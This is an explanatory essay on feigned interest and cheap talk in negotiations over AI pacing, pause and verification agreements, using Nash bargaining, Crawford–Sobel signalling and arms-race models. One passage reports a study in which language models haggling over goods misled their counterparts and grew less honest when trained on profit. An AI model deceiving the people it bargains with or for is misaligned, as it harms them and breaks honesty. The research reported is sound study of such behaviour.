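# Feigned interest in bargaining over AI safety and verification agreements

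## What is being bargained over, and why anyone would pretend to want a deal

In bargaining, feigned interest means pretending to want an agreement, or one of its terms, more than one does. Feigned reluctance is the reverse and is more familiar. For example, a house buyer who loves a place might complain to the agent about the kitchen. Both now matter for artificial intelligence because AI companies and governments have begun to negotiate over how fast the technology should advance, what warning they owe each other when a system misbehaves, and who may inspect whom. Pretence is easy in such talks because outsiders can rarely see a company's or a government's real motives, and negotiators give up very little by saying they want a deal.

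The parties are frontier developers and the governments of the United States and China. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In September 2026, several of their leaders said that development should slow down, generally on the condition that rivals slowed too. The same month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The talks among companies and the talks between governments depend on each other. Competing companies that jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law, so they want their government's approval, and a government that promises restraint to another country has to impose it on its own companies.

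### From an incident hotline to a pause

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses "verification" to mean anything that gives one party more confidence that the other is keeping to the rules, usually because it would expose a breach. Scher and Thiergart add that access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, an inspector inside a data centre may be enough where no device can yet check what the centre is computing.

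How much of this an agreement needs depends on what it restricts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked possible accords between the United States and its adversaries by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the easiest, followed by shared tests before release, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and finally a general slowdown or pause.

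An agreement to send alerts probably ranks below all of these, since neither side gives up any capability by joining. The United States and China have the outline of one. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet on a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. To verify such an agreement, each side would have to detect alerts that the other should have sent but didn't. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied a set of eight reporting criteria to ten AI incidents and found that the criteria work only as well as the definitions and data they rely on. California's law SB 53, for example, counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as a critical incident only if death, injury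 or property damage follows. Under an international rule with that wording, a government that learned of a stolen model could stay silent without breaking the rule, as long as no such harm had followed.

A requirement to test models before release is more demanding. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that developers test each frontier model for how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing it widely. Reading the test score is easy, but a checker also has to know that the tested model is the one customers get and that no untested model is running in an undeclared data centre. The paper therefore splits verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power are what their owners claim and ruling out undeclared uses. Six AI companies have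 accepted a related but looser domestic arrangement, a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Pace is hard to observe from outside because a company can space out its releases while its research continues at full speed. Amodei's remedy is to give evaluators from independent organisations "ongoing, employee-like access" so they can watch the training process as well as the finished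 model. Anthropic has committed to admitting them. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told reporters that the arrangement remains company-controlled until the companies make firm, public commitments. This seems right, since a company that can withdraw evaluators' access has some influence over them.

A full pause is the hardest of these to agree on, and Amodei calls it infeasible and undesirable. It is simpler to check in one respect, because any large training run would be a violation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and outlaw computing clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia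 H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

Verification then largely means finding chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into watching chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding existing chips that have been hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing power. They report that of some 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to an owning company and had identified the facilities housing only 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. Verification also can't rely on chips alone, because better algorithms can raise capabilities on the same hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate ways to check limits on research itself, some aimed at covert projects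 and others at organisations or chips that a state has declared.

### Outside options and the Nash split

A party's outside option is what it gets if the talks produce no agreement. For a frontier developer, that usually means continuing to race. A party's reservation value is the worst terms it would accept over its outside option. For example, a company might accept on-site evaluators and a three-month delay but walk away if the delay were six months. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that both sides prefer to their outside options. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the seller could sell elsewhere for $1 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $2, so any price in between suits both.

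If each knows the other's limit, they may well settle on $1.50. That midpoint is an instance of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Nash proposed that a reasonable division should waste nothing and treat identical bargainers identically. It also should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, or change when someone removes options the parties had not chosen. The only division that meets all of these conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options.

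Suppose two parties are dividing 10 units, and the first has an outside option of 3 and the second an outside option of 1. If they receive x and y, where x + y = 10, the Nash bargaining solution maximises (x − 3)(y − 1). The agreement adds 6 units to the 4 they could get without it, and the product is largest when they share those 6 equally. The first party then gets 3 + 3 = 6 and the second gets 1 + 3 = 4.

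This calculation assumes that both sides know both outside options. In practice, a party's outside option and reservation value are usually private information, known only to that party. Suppose the first party persuades the second that its outside option is 5. Only 4 units then seem to be left to share, so each side takes 2 of them, and the first party ends up with 7 units and the second with 3. In general, the first party gains half a unit for every unit by which it exaggerates, until the second party sees no gain from the deal.

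| Outside option the first party claims (true value 3) | First party gets | Second party gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 8 | 2 |
| more than 9 | 3 (no deal) | 1 (no deal) |

The second party can also exaggerate its outside option. If it claims 6 while the first claims 5, the claims add up to 11, the bargaining range seems to be empty, and the two lose the 6 units they could have shared had both been honest. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides have private information, no voluntary procedure that gives each side a reason to be honest can in general guarantee that they reach every worthwhile deal.

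It is less clear whether the lie helps the liar in practice. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had copies of five language models haggle over cheap household goods, such as soap and tinned tuna, and in some rounds told only one side both price limits. The informed side misled the other fairly consistently, scoring between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale that runs from 0 (outright lies) to 4. It still got only 28 to 42 per cent of the surplus on average, because it tended to concede towards the uninformed side's ambitious opening offer. Training the models on profit made them better bargainers but less honest. Language models haggling over household goods are very different from superpowers negotiating an agreement, so this is weak evidence about diplomats, but it does show that a bargainer can mislead the other side and still do badly.

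### Why anyone would seem eager

In the table, a first party that claims an outside option of 1 when it has 3 gets 5 units instead of 6. Since seeming keen leads to a worse deal, one would expect bargainers to understate their interest, and a party that exaggerates it needs a special reason.

One reason to feign interest in a deal is to draw the other party into talks it would otherwise refuse. Suppose the first party's outside option is worth 5 units, and that joining the talks means a loss of 2.5 units for the second party, perhaps in disclosed secrets or political capital. If the first party is honest, the second stays away, because it would gain 2 from the deal (3 units instead of 1) but lose 2.5 by negotiating. If the first party claims its outside option is worth only 3, the second expects to gain 3 from a deal and joins the talks. Once the second party has taken the 2.5-unit loss,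 the first can reveal its true outside option and settle at 7 for itself and 3 for the second. The first party ends up 2 units above its outside option, and the second ends up half a unit worse off than if it had stayed away.

There are at least six motives for feigning interest, and a party may have several at once:

- It keeps the other side at the table when honest indifference would end the talks.
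- A party that pretends to care about some term has created something to concede, and can later give it up for a price.
- Negotiations buy time, since rivals and regulators often hold off while talks continue.
- Talks are a way to learn secrets: a negotiator who discusses inspections has to describe, at least roughly, what there is to inspect.
- Voters, customers, investors and allies may think better of whoever appears to want the agreement, so a party can profit from impressing an audience even if the talks go nowhere.
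- A party may sign in order to cheat, because the other side's restraint is worth having.

Observers have attributed the audience motive to AI companies. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a reading of Amodei's first essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, though he himself takes the essay at face value. Having this motive is not evidence that a company is pretending, because a company that sincerely wanted a slowdown would also benefit from the good press.

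Feigning interest in a deal as a whole is puzzling because it tends to worsen a party's terms, but feigning interest in a single issue is much easier to explain. A government that declares it could never sign without relief from chip export controls is announcing a demanding reservation value. If the declaration is false, the government is exaggerating its interest in export controls to appear more reluctant to accept a deal, as the first party did when it turned a 3 into a 5.

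A party's stance on inspections does not reliably show whether it wants a deal. It may demand inspections because it wants a deal that will hold. It may also demand them because it wants no deal and knows the other side will refuse, which lets it appear to be the one that took safety seriously. Refusing inspections does not prove bad faith either. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can compromise sensitive information, so a party may want the agreement and still worry about exposing its models and code.

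### Two games, two meanings of sincerity

Even a party that truly wants an agreement may not intend to keep it. Whether it does depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes, and game theorists distinguish two rankings that are easy to confuse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would most like to cheat while the other complies, whereas in an assurance game, each side would most like both sides to cooperate. The payoffs below are arbitrary except for their order.

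| Outcome for a party | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races while the other holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each party gets one unit more by racing than by holding back, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. In the assurance game, the best choice depends on how much a party trusts the other to hold back. If it puts the probability of that at p, holding back has an expected value of 4p + (1 − p) and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), so it should hold back whenever p is at least one half.

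A party to a prisoner's dilemma can therefore sincerely say that it wants a pause, since 3 is better than 2, while planning to break the pause in secret, so its sincerity is no guide to whether it will comply. To deter such a party, verification has to make a breakout (a secret advance while the others keep to the pause) likely enough to be detected. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models an AI pause with secret advances and costly monitoring, and finds that the pause can hold so long as neither country has to spend more on deterring a breakout than the pause is worth to it. In an assurance game, a party that sincerely wants the pause will also keep it if it trusts the other side, so verification only has to reassure, and a fairly modest amount might be enough.

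It is hard to tell from the usual arguments which game the AI powers are playing. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and Baker and colleagues note that one-sided restraint could leave a state at a strategic disadvantage. Both points concern holding back alone, which is a party's worst outcome in either game. The games differ over whether a party would like to be the only one racing, and that depends largely on how dangerous it believes the race is for the winner. A party that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in human extinction, as Scher and colleagues fear, would not want to race even alone, while one that believes "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes President Trump, clearly would. A remark like Trump's could also be a show of reluctance made for bargaining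 purposes.

A party's ranking of the outcomes is thus also private information, and the temptation to misstate it is usually that of a party with prisoner's dilemma preferences to claim assurance preferences. If the other side believes the claim and holds back as a result, the party making it gets a payoff of 4 instead of 2. A party that really has assurance preferences will make the same claim, possibly in the same words.

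## When a statement of interest can be believed

A party feigning interest in an agreement can use the same words as a sincere one. Economists call such words cheap talk: statements that are free to make, bind no one, and can't be checked. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that cheap talk can still carry information, because listeners act on it and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and a worker knows her own ability. She has no reason to lie about it if able people enjoy the demanding job and others find it miserable. But if everyone wants the demanding job because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

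### How much a costless message conveys

Most negotiations fall between those two cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows something and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects both. In an equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing its own strategy alone. In every equilibrium of this model, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

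Suppose a developer knows how many weeks of safety testing its next model needs, and any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A government will order a delay and wants it to match the need, while the developer wants it to be 10 weeks shorter. If the government believed exact figures, a developer that needed 50 weeks would claim 40. If the government added 10 weeks to every claim, the developer would claim 30. Each further correction would lead to a lower claim, so the government can't trust exact figures.

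A vaguer message can be believed. Suppose the developer says only "short" or "long", and the government takes "short" to mean a need of up to 70 weeks and "long" to mean anything above that. The government then orders a delay equal to the average need in that range, which is 35 weeks for "short" and 85 for "long". A developer that needs exactly 70 weeks would like a delay of 60, which is 25 weeks away from either order, so it has no preference between the two words. One that needs 80 weeks would like 70, which is closer to 85 than to 35. It truthfully says "long" because saying "short" would get it a much shorter delay than it wants.

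The more the parties disagree, the less detail they can credibly communicate. If the developer wanted only 5 weeks less than the government did, they could use three ranges instead of two. If it wanted at least 25 weeks less, no message would convey anything. A vague statement of interest in an AI agreement may therefore be as much as the speaker can credibly say, rather than an evasion.

These figures are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores everything the speaker says and the speaker gains nothing by being informative. Farrell and Rabin find that outcome absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie. They think people start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

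### Keen or not keen

Parties bargaining over a price have less reason to talk honestly, since each party's gain is the other's loss. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, prove that if a seller has one good to sell and simply names a price, talking beforehand cannot improve the result for either side. In one of their examples, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, and the seller's cost is either $40 or nothing. Without talk, the seller always charges $50, so a buyer who values the good at $10 never gets it, even when it costs the seller nothing.

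The buyer could propose a code in which "A" means the value is $100 or $10 and "B" means it is $50. After "A", a seller with a cost of $40 would charge $100 and a seller with no cost would charge $10. After "B", either seller would charge $50. If the buyer stuck to this code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and can expect to gain $24 by saying "A". The seller can work this out and so ignores the message.

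Announcements can be more informative if sounding lukewarm might end the talks. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), a buyer and a seller each announce whether they are keen, then submit sealed bids. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two bids. The version below keeps this structure but uses simpler bids, so its thresholds and prices differ from the paper's.

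The buyer's and the seller's reservation values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each party knows only its own. A buyer whose value is 70 or above announces "keen", and so does a seller whose value is 30 or below.

| | Seller says "keen" | Seller says "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "keen" | They trade at 50 | They trade at 60 if the seller would accept that |
| Buyer says "not keen" | They trade at 40 if the buyer would pay that | No trade |

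Each side's bid depends on what both have announced. If only the buyer has said "keen", both expect a price of 60, and each bids 60 if that price is acceptable. The buyer would pay more by bidding higher and would lose the deal by bidding lower. If neither has said "keen", the buyer bids 0 and the seller asks for 100. Neither can then get a deal by changing only their own bid, unless they accept a price that leaves them nothing to gain.

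Now suppose a buyer has a reservation value of 90. The seller has a 30 per cent chance of being keen, and a 30 per cent chance of not being keen but still accepting 60. If the buyer says "keen", the expected gain is 0.3 × (90 − 50) + 0.3 × (90 − 60) = 21. If the buyer says "not keen", only keen sellers trade, and the expected gain is 0.3 × (90 − 40) = 15. Saying "keen" raises the chance of a deal from 30 to 60 per cent, but also raises the average price from 40 to 55.

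| Buyer's reservation value | Expected gain from saying "keen" | Expected gain from saying "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 21 | 15 |
| 70 | 9 | 9 |
| 65 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 3 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The buyer at 65 is feigning reluctance. This buyer would profit at any of the three prices but does better by sounding indifferent, whereas the buyer at 90 would lose too much from failed talks to risk this. The same holds for sellers, with high and low values reversed.

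Nobody in the table gains from feigning interest, but a small change would give some buyers a reason to do it. If sellers walked away from every buyer who said "not keen", all buyers above 50 would say "keen", including those between 50 and 70 who now say "not keen". None of the three prices suits the buyer at 30, so this buyer loses nothing by falsely claiming to be keen and would do so for any small reward from outside the deal.

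There is good evidence that this trade-off exists in real markets. In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online bargaining interactions and argued that some sellers use round numbers to signal that they would accept a lower price for a quick sale. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell.

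A similar logic may apply to threats between states. In the model in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2024), a less resolved state may choose not to copy the large demands of a more resolved one, even though it could always back down from war, because asking for too much might get it less from the negotiation. A government that demands large concessions before it will discuss AI limits is taking that risk, which makes its reluctance somewhat more believable.

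### Why some worthwhile deals fail

In the example above, a buyer who would pay 69 and a seller who would accept 31 both say "not keen" and leave without trading, although they could have shared a gain of 38 units. Half of all possible pairs would gain from trading, but only 27 per cent of all pairs trade.

A cleverer procedure could not save all the lost deals, by the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite mentioned earlier. The theorem applies under these conditions:

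- Each party knows its own reservation value and only the odds of the other's.
- The two values are independent, and their ranges overlap, so that a trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Each party cares only about its expected gain and can refuse to take part after learning its own value.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

Getting a buyer and a seller to state their values honestly can require outside money. A buyer has no reason to understate their value if the price doesn't depend on what they say, so a procedure could charge the buyer the seller's reservation value. By the same reasoning, it could pay the seller the buyer's value. But if the seller's value is 30 and the buyer's is 80, the buyer pays 30, the seller receives 80, and someone else has to supply the remaining 50. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that every procedure that secures all the worthwhile trades runs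 a deficit on average.

If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, the best procedure that needs no outside subsidy allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. Under this rule, 28 per cent of pairs trade, and they capture about 84 per cent of the possible gains. The keen-or-not-keen example captures 81 per cent. Sealed bids without any talk can reach the 84 per cent limit, so talk does not increase the total gains in this example, but it does change which pairs trade. A buyer at 75 and a seller at 55 trade after the buyer says "keen", though the gap is only 20.

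Negotiations over an AI agreement can collapse even when both governments want a deal, because each may hold out for better terms. An observer would find it hard to tell this from bad faith, so a collapse alone doesn't show that one side was pretending.

The theorem also suggests when failure is avoidable. If both parties are certain that particular terms are better for both than no agreement, they can adopt those terms. This may be why an incident channel is easier to agree on than a pause. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that a procedure can also secure every worthwhile trade if it only has to offer each party an expected gain before that party learns its own values. Governments could therefore agree on how to handle a serious AI incident before anyone knows whose laboratory will have one.

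People also seem to be more honest than the theory assumes. *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (Valley, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) found that experimental subjects who could talk before bargaining did better than any equilibrium allows, especially when they talked face to face. Pairs did this by settling on a single price that reflected both parties' values. Farrell and Rabin took earlier results from the same group as a sign that some people tell the truth even when they have an incentive to lie. This may not carry over to professional negotiators with instructions from a government or a board.

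### How talk can stop a race

A pause depends on what each party will do as well as what it wants. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement of intent. The statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it, and self-signalling if only a speaker who meant it would want the listener to believe it.

A promise to hold back fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, because the speaker prefers to race whatever the other party does. In the assurance game, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling. A party that intends to race gets 3 if the other holds back and only 2 if the other races, so it also wants its promise to be believed. Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that this makes the promise worthless. Farrell and Rabin found his argument strong but suspected that talk would still help.

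*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that a statement of interest can help even when a few parties would arm no matter what. In the paper's model, two countries simultaneously decide whether to build new weapons. The cost of building, c, differs between countries, and each country knows only its own. A country that builds alone gains an advantage worth μ, and a country that holds back while the other builds loses d.

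| | The other builds | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Build | −c | μ − c |
| Hold back | −d | 0 |

A country whose cost c is below μ always builds. Any other country prefers that neither side build, but it will build if it is sure the other will, because d is larger than any possible c.

Fear alone can then start a race. Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, μ is 1 and d is 120, so that only 1 per cent of countries would build regardless. A country that thinks the other will build with probability p builds if c is less than (1 − p)μ + pd. When p is 1 per cent, every country with a cost below 2.19 builds. Each side can work this out and raises its estimate of p to 2.19 per cent, so every country with a cost below about 3.6 builds. The reasoning repeats, and by the eighteenth step every country builds. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever F(c) × d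 is at least c for every possible c, where F(c) is the share of countries with costs below c.

Now let each country announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before it decides. One might expect warlike countries to say "Hawk" and peaceful ones to say "Dove", but Baliga and Sjöström show that this arrangement leads to a race for certain. An admitted hawk frightens the other side into building, so warlike countries would rather call themselves doves. The equilibrium that works has three groups. With the numbers above, it looks like this:

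| Group | Cost of building | Share | Announces | Then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 15.3 | 15% | "Dove" | Builds |
| Fairly tough | 15.3 to 20.5 | 5% | "Hawk" | Builds unless the other also said "Hawk" |
| Normal | Above 20.5 | 80% | "Dove" | Holds back if the other also said "Dove" |

The middle group admits to being hawkish because these countries care most about matching what the other side does, and saying "Hawk" removes the doubt about what that will be. Two countries that both say "Hawk" can safely hold back, since each has shown that it would not build regardless of what the other does.

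At the lower threshold, a country is indifferent between the two announcements. Saying "Hawk" saves it the cost of building when it meets another hawk, which is worth 5.2 per cent of 15.3, or about 0.8. Saying "Dove" lets it build alone against a normal country, which is worth 79.5 per cent of 1, also about 0.8. At the upper threshold, a country's savings from holding back as a dove balance the risk that a very tough country will exploit it.

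The admissions of the middle group also keep fear from spreading. Without talk, each country builds because it expects others with slightly lower costs to build. After two announcements of "Dove", both sides know that neither has a cost between 15.3 and 20.5, so the fear can't spread from countries with costs below that range to countries with costs above it.

With these numbers, neither country builds in 63 per cent of meetings, compared with none when they cannot talk. Both build in 12 per cent, and in 24 per cent a very tough country builds alone against a normal one. A normal country with a cost of 50 expects to lose about 21 units, instead of the 50 it would lose if a race were certain. If μ were only 0.18, neither would build in 81 per cent of meetings, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that this share approaches 100 per cent as countries that would always build become rarer.

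A country that intends to arm regardless gains a lot by sounding peaceful. If it says "Dove", it has a 79 per cent chance of finding the other side unarmed, compared with 5 per cent if it says "Hawk". Nothing in the equilibrium exposes such a country. Normal countries tolerate occasional deception because a guaranteed arms race would be worse for them. Baliga and Sjöström show that any arrangement of talk that prevents some races also sometimes lets countries that would always build arm alone.

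Baliga and Sjöström find historical cases for each group. In their account, Britain was a sincere dove when it tried to avert a naval race with Germany in 1912. Hitler was an insincere dove in 1935, when he agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's. Ronald Reagan took the hawkish line, calling the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and later concluded successful arms control agreements with it. Baliga and Sjöström assigned these labels with hindsight, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it. The cases do suggest that a government's tone is a poor guide to whether it will accept restraint.

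### How AI talks differ from these models

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, talk helps only if the advantage of acting alone is small, and they say it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. Peaceful statements therefore deserve little weight when they come from a government that expects the winner of the AI race to take everything. The most useful thing to learn in such talks may be how dangerous the other side thinks the race is for the winner.

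Adding parties makes trust harder. In the example, a country that says "Dove" has an 84 per cent chance of being a normal one. If four frontier developers had to rely on each other and the same odds applied independently to each, a sincere developer that heard "Dove" from all three rivals could be only 59 per cent confident that they all meant it. The figure is rough because the thresholds would shift with more players, but the difficulty would matter for any slowdown that a single defector could ruin.

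A statement of interest should be easier to believe when the parties will meet again. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that the buyer's code of "A" and "B", which fails in a single sale, could work if the parties dealt with each other repeatedly or a third party enforced it. They also show that talk can be useful in repeated sales of a single good. AI companies and governments will meet many times, and one that lies today may not be believed next year. That risk deters lying only if the lie comes out while the liar still needs the others' trust. A developer that expected a secret lead to decide the contest would not worry much about its reputation afterwards.

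AI negotiations also cover several terms at once, and Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser show that talk can be informative when there is more than one thing to trade. In one example, a dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer can first say which colour they prefer. Some buyers will take only their favourite colour, and others care little about colour but will pay more. An honest statement raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the buyer's expected gain from $0.50 to $2. The United States and China might also benefit from saying whether they care more about incident alerts or inspections, as long as neither misstates its priorities to get something in return.

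Such questions can harm the party that answers them. In another of their examples, a seller with two goods asks which one the buyer values more and treats silence as an answer. The seller's expected profit rises by $4, all of it at the buyer's expense. A sincere negotiator may therefore have reason to be wary when a counterpart asks for a list of priorities.

Public statements are the most serious complication, because a company that offers to slow down if its rivals do is also addressing regulators, customers and investors. In the keen-or-not-keen example, "keen" is informative because saying it leads to a worse price. Suppose that a buyer who says "keen" also earns public credit worth 1 unit, and that sellers respond as before. Buyers between 67 and 70 now say "keen", and so does every buyer below 43, including those who would refuse every price on offer. If the credit is worth more than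 3 units, every buyer says "keen" and sellers learn nothing from it. Public enthusiasm for an AI agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same words in private, at least where the public approves of agreements. Where voters distrust the rival and punish leaders who seem soft, a public statement of interest is more believable because it can hurt the leader who makes it.

Publicity also affects what happens after talks fail. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models messages of peace that ill-intentioned parties can imitate. In the model, such messages make conflict less likely to begin, and if they stay private, they don't affect how long a conflict lasts. But even a small chance of a leak makes conflicts last longer, because a leak can create a public record of failed reconciliation. Governments therefore have a reason to make their first approaches about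 AI limits through back channels, though outsiders will then have less evidence of whether anyone was sincere.

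## Pretending to care about an issue in order to concede it

An agreement with several terms lets the parties trade one term for another. If one government mainly wants prompt alerts about AI incidents and the other mainly wants looser export controls on chips, each can give way on the term it cares less about. Both then do better than if they had met halfway on everything. To make such a trade, each side has to learn what the other cares about, often from little more than what the other says. A party can exploit this by pretending to care about a term and then conceding it in return for something it really wants. It can do this with a demand for inspections, or with any other term on which the other side badly wants its own way.

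### What the lie is worth

In a hypothetical example, parties X and Y have 10 units of issue A to divide, each worth one point to either party. They must also decide who gets issue B, which is worth 4 points to Y and nothing to X. Without a deal, both get nothing.

Suppose X admits that it has no use for B. They split A evenly and Y takes B, so X gets 5 points and Y gets 9. Now suppose X insists that it needs B, then "concedes" it for 2 more units of A. X then gets 7 points, and Y gets 3 + 4 = 7.

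X gains 2 points by lying, but only because the two would otherwise have split A evenly. Under the Nash bargaining solution, X would have got 7 points by telling the truth. If X receives a units of A and Y receives everything else, the product of their gains is a(14 − a), which is largest when a is 7. Y gains so much from B that the Nash solution gives X the larger share of A even without the lie.

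Lying about B can then only hurt X. If X claims B is worth less than 4 points to it, Y still seems to value B more, and the outcome doesn't change. If X claims B is worth 6 points, it seems to value B more than Y does, and the Nash solution gives B to X. The product is now (a + 6)(10 − a), which is largest when a is 2. X ends up with B, which it has no use for, and 2 units of A, while Y gets 8 points.

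The lie works better when X would keep B if the talks failed. For example, a developer might offer to cancel a product that it never meant to release. When X exaggerates B's value, it then also exaggerates its outside option. If it claims that B is worth 2 points, the Nash solution maximises (a − 2)(14 − a), which gives X 8 units of A. A claim of 6 still backfires, because the two sides then leave B with X and split A evenly.

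| How they settle | What X claims B is worth to it | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split A evenly | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Split A evenly, then Y pays X 2 units to give up B | More than 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Nash solution; nobody has B without a deal | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Nash solution; nobody has B without a deal | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Nash solution; X keeps B without a deal | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Nash solution; X keeps B without a deal | 2 | 8 | 6 |
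| Nash solution; X keeps B without a deal | 6 | 5 | 5 |

X's gain therefore depends on how the parties strike deals. A false priority helps the pretender if the parties start from an even split and feel that every concession deserves one in return, or if the pretender already holds what it offers to give up. It hurts the pretender badly if the other side takes an exaggerated claim at face value. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, likewise warn that a bargainer who pretends to value what the other side wants may get "the lion's share of the wrong one".

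### When both sides misstate their preferences

Y can lie too. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studies the simplest case, in which two parties use the Nash solution to divide a single good. Everyone knows that both want more of it, but each can lie about how quickly extra units lose their value. The Nash solution gives a smaller share to a party that cares most about the first few units, because that party is anxious not to leave with nothing. Whatever the other side reports, it does best to claim that the last unit is worth as much to it as the first, which is a mild form of feigned interest. If both parties do this, they split the good equally.

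In *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, Kıbrıs (2008) gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and is negotiating the tariff it may charge on the Union's goods. Suppose the tariff can be anything from 0 to 1, the country's payoff is the square root of the tariff, and the Union loses the same amount from each equal increase. If the country is honest, the Nash solution sets the tariff at a third. If it claims to value each equal increase the same, the tariff rises to a half.

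Crawford and Varian's result assumes that nobody may claim that each extra unit is worth more to them than the last. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, drops this assumption and finds that many outcomes become possible. In his example, the more cautious of two parties would get a third of the goods if both were honest, and half under Crawford and Varian's assumption. Without the assumption, that party may get anything from a quarter to a half, and whichever side can commit to its claim first can choose the outcome.

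A party can misstate which issue it cares about only when there are several. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) considers this case. Suppose the parties each receive half of everything and then trade at fixed prices until neither wants to trade any more, and neither may ask for more of a good than exists. Sobel proved that any division they could reach this way with their true preferences can also result from bargaining in which both lie and each lie is the best reply to the other. The theorem covers the Nash solution and several alternatives to it.

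In the example, X and Y would each start with 5 units of A and half of B. The price of all of B would be between 0 and 4 units of A, so X would sell its half for between 0 and 2. At the lowest price, X would end up with 5 points and Y with 9. At the highest, each would have 7.

Y can lie by playing down its interest in B. If X admits that B is worthless to it, Y can claim that B is worth almost nothing to Y either. The Nash solution then gives Y all of B and about half of A, so X gets roughly 5 points and Y roughly 9. But if X first claims that B is worth 3 points to it, Y can't claim less than that without losing B. Y's best reply is to claim slightly more than 3, which gives X about 6.5 points and Y about 7.5. Feigning interest in B therefore protects X from Y's lie, though X still can't get more than the 7 points it would have had if both had been honest.

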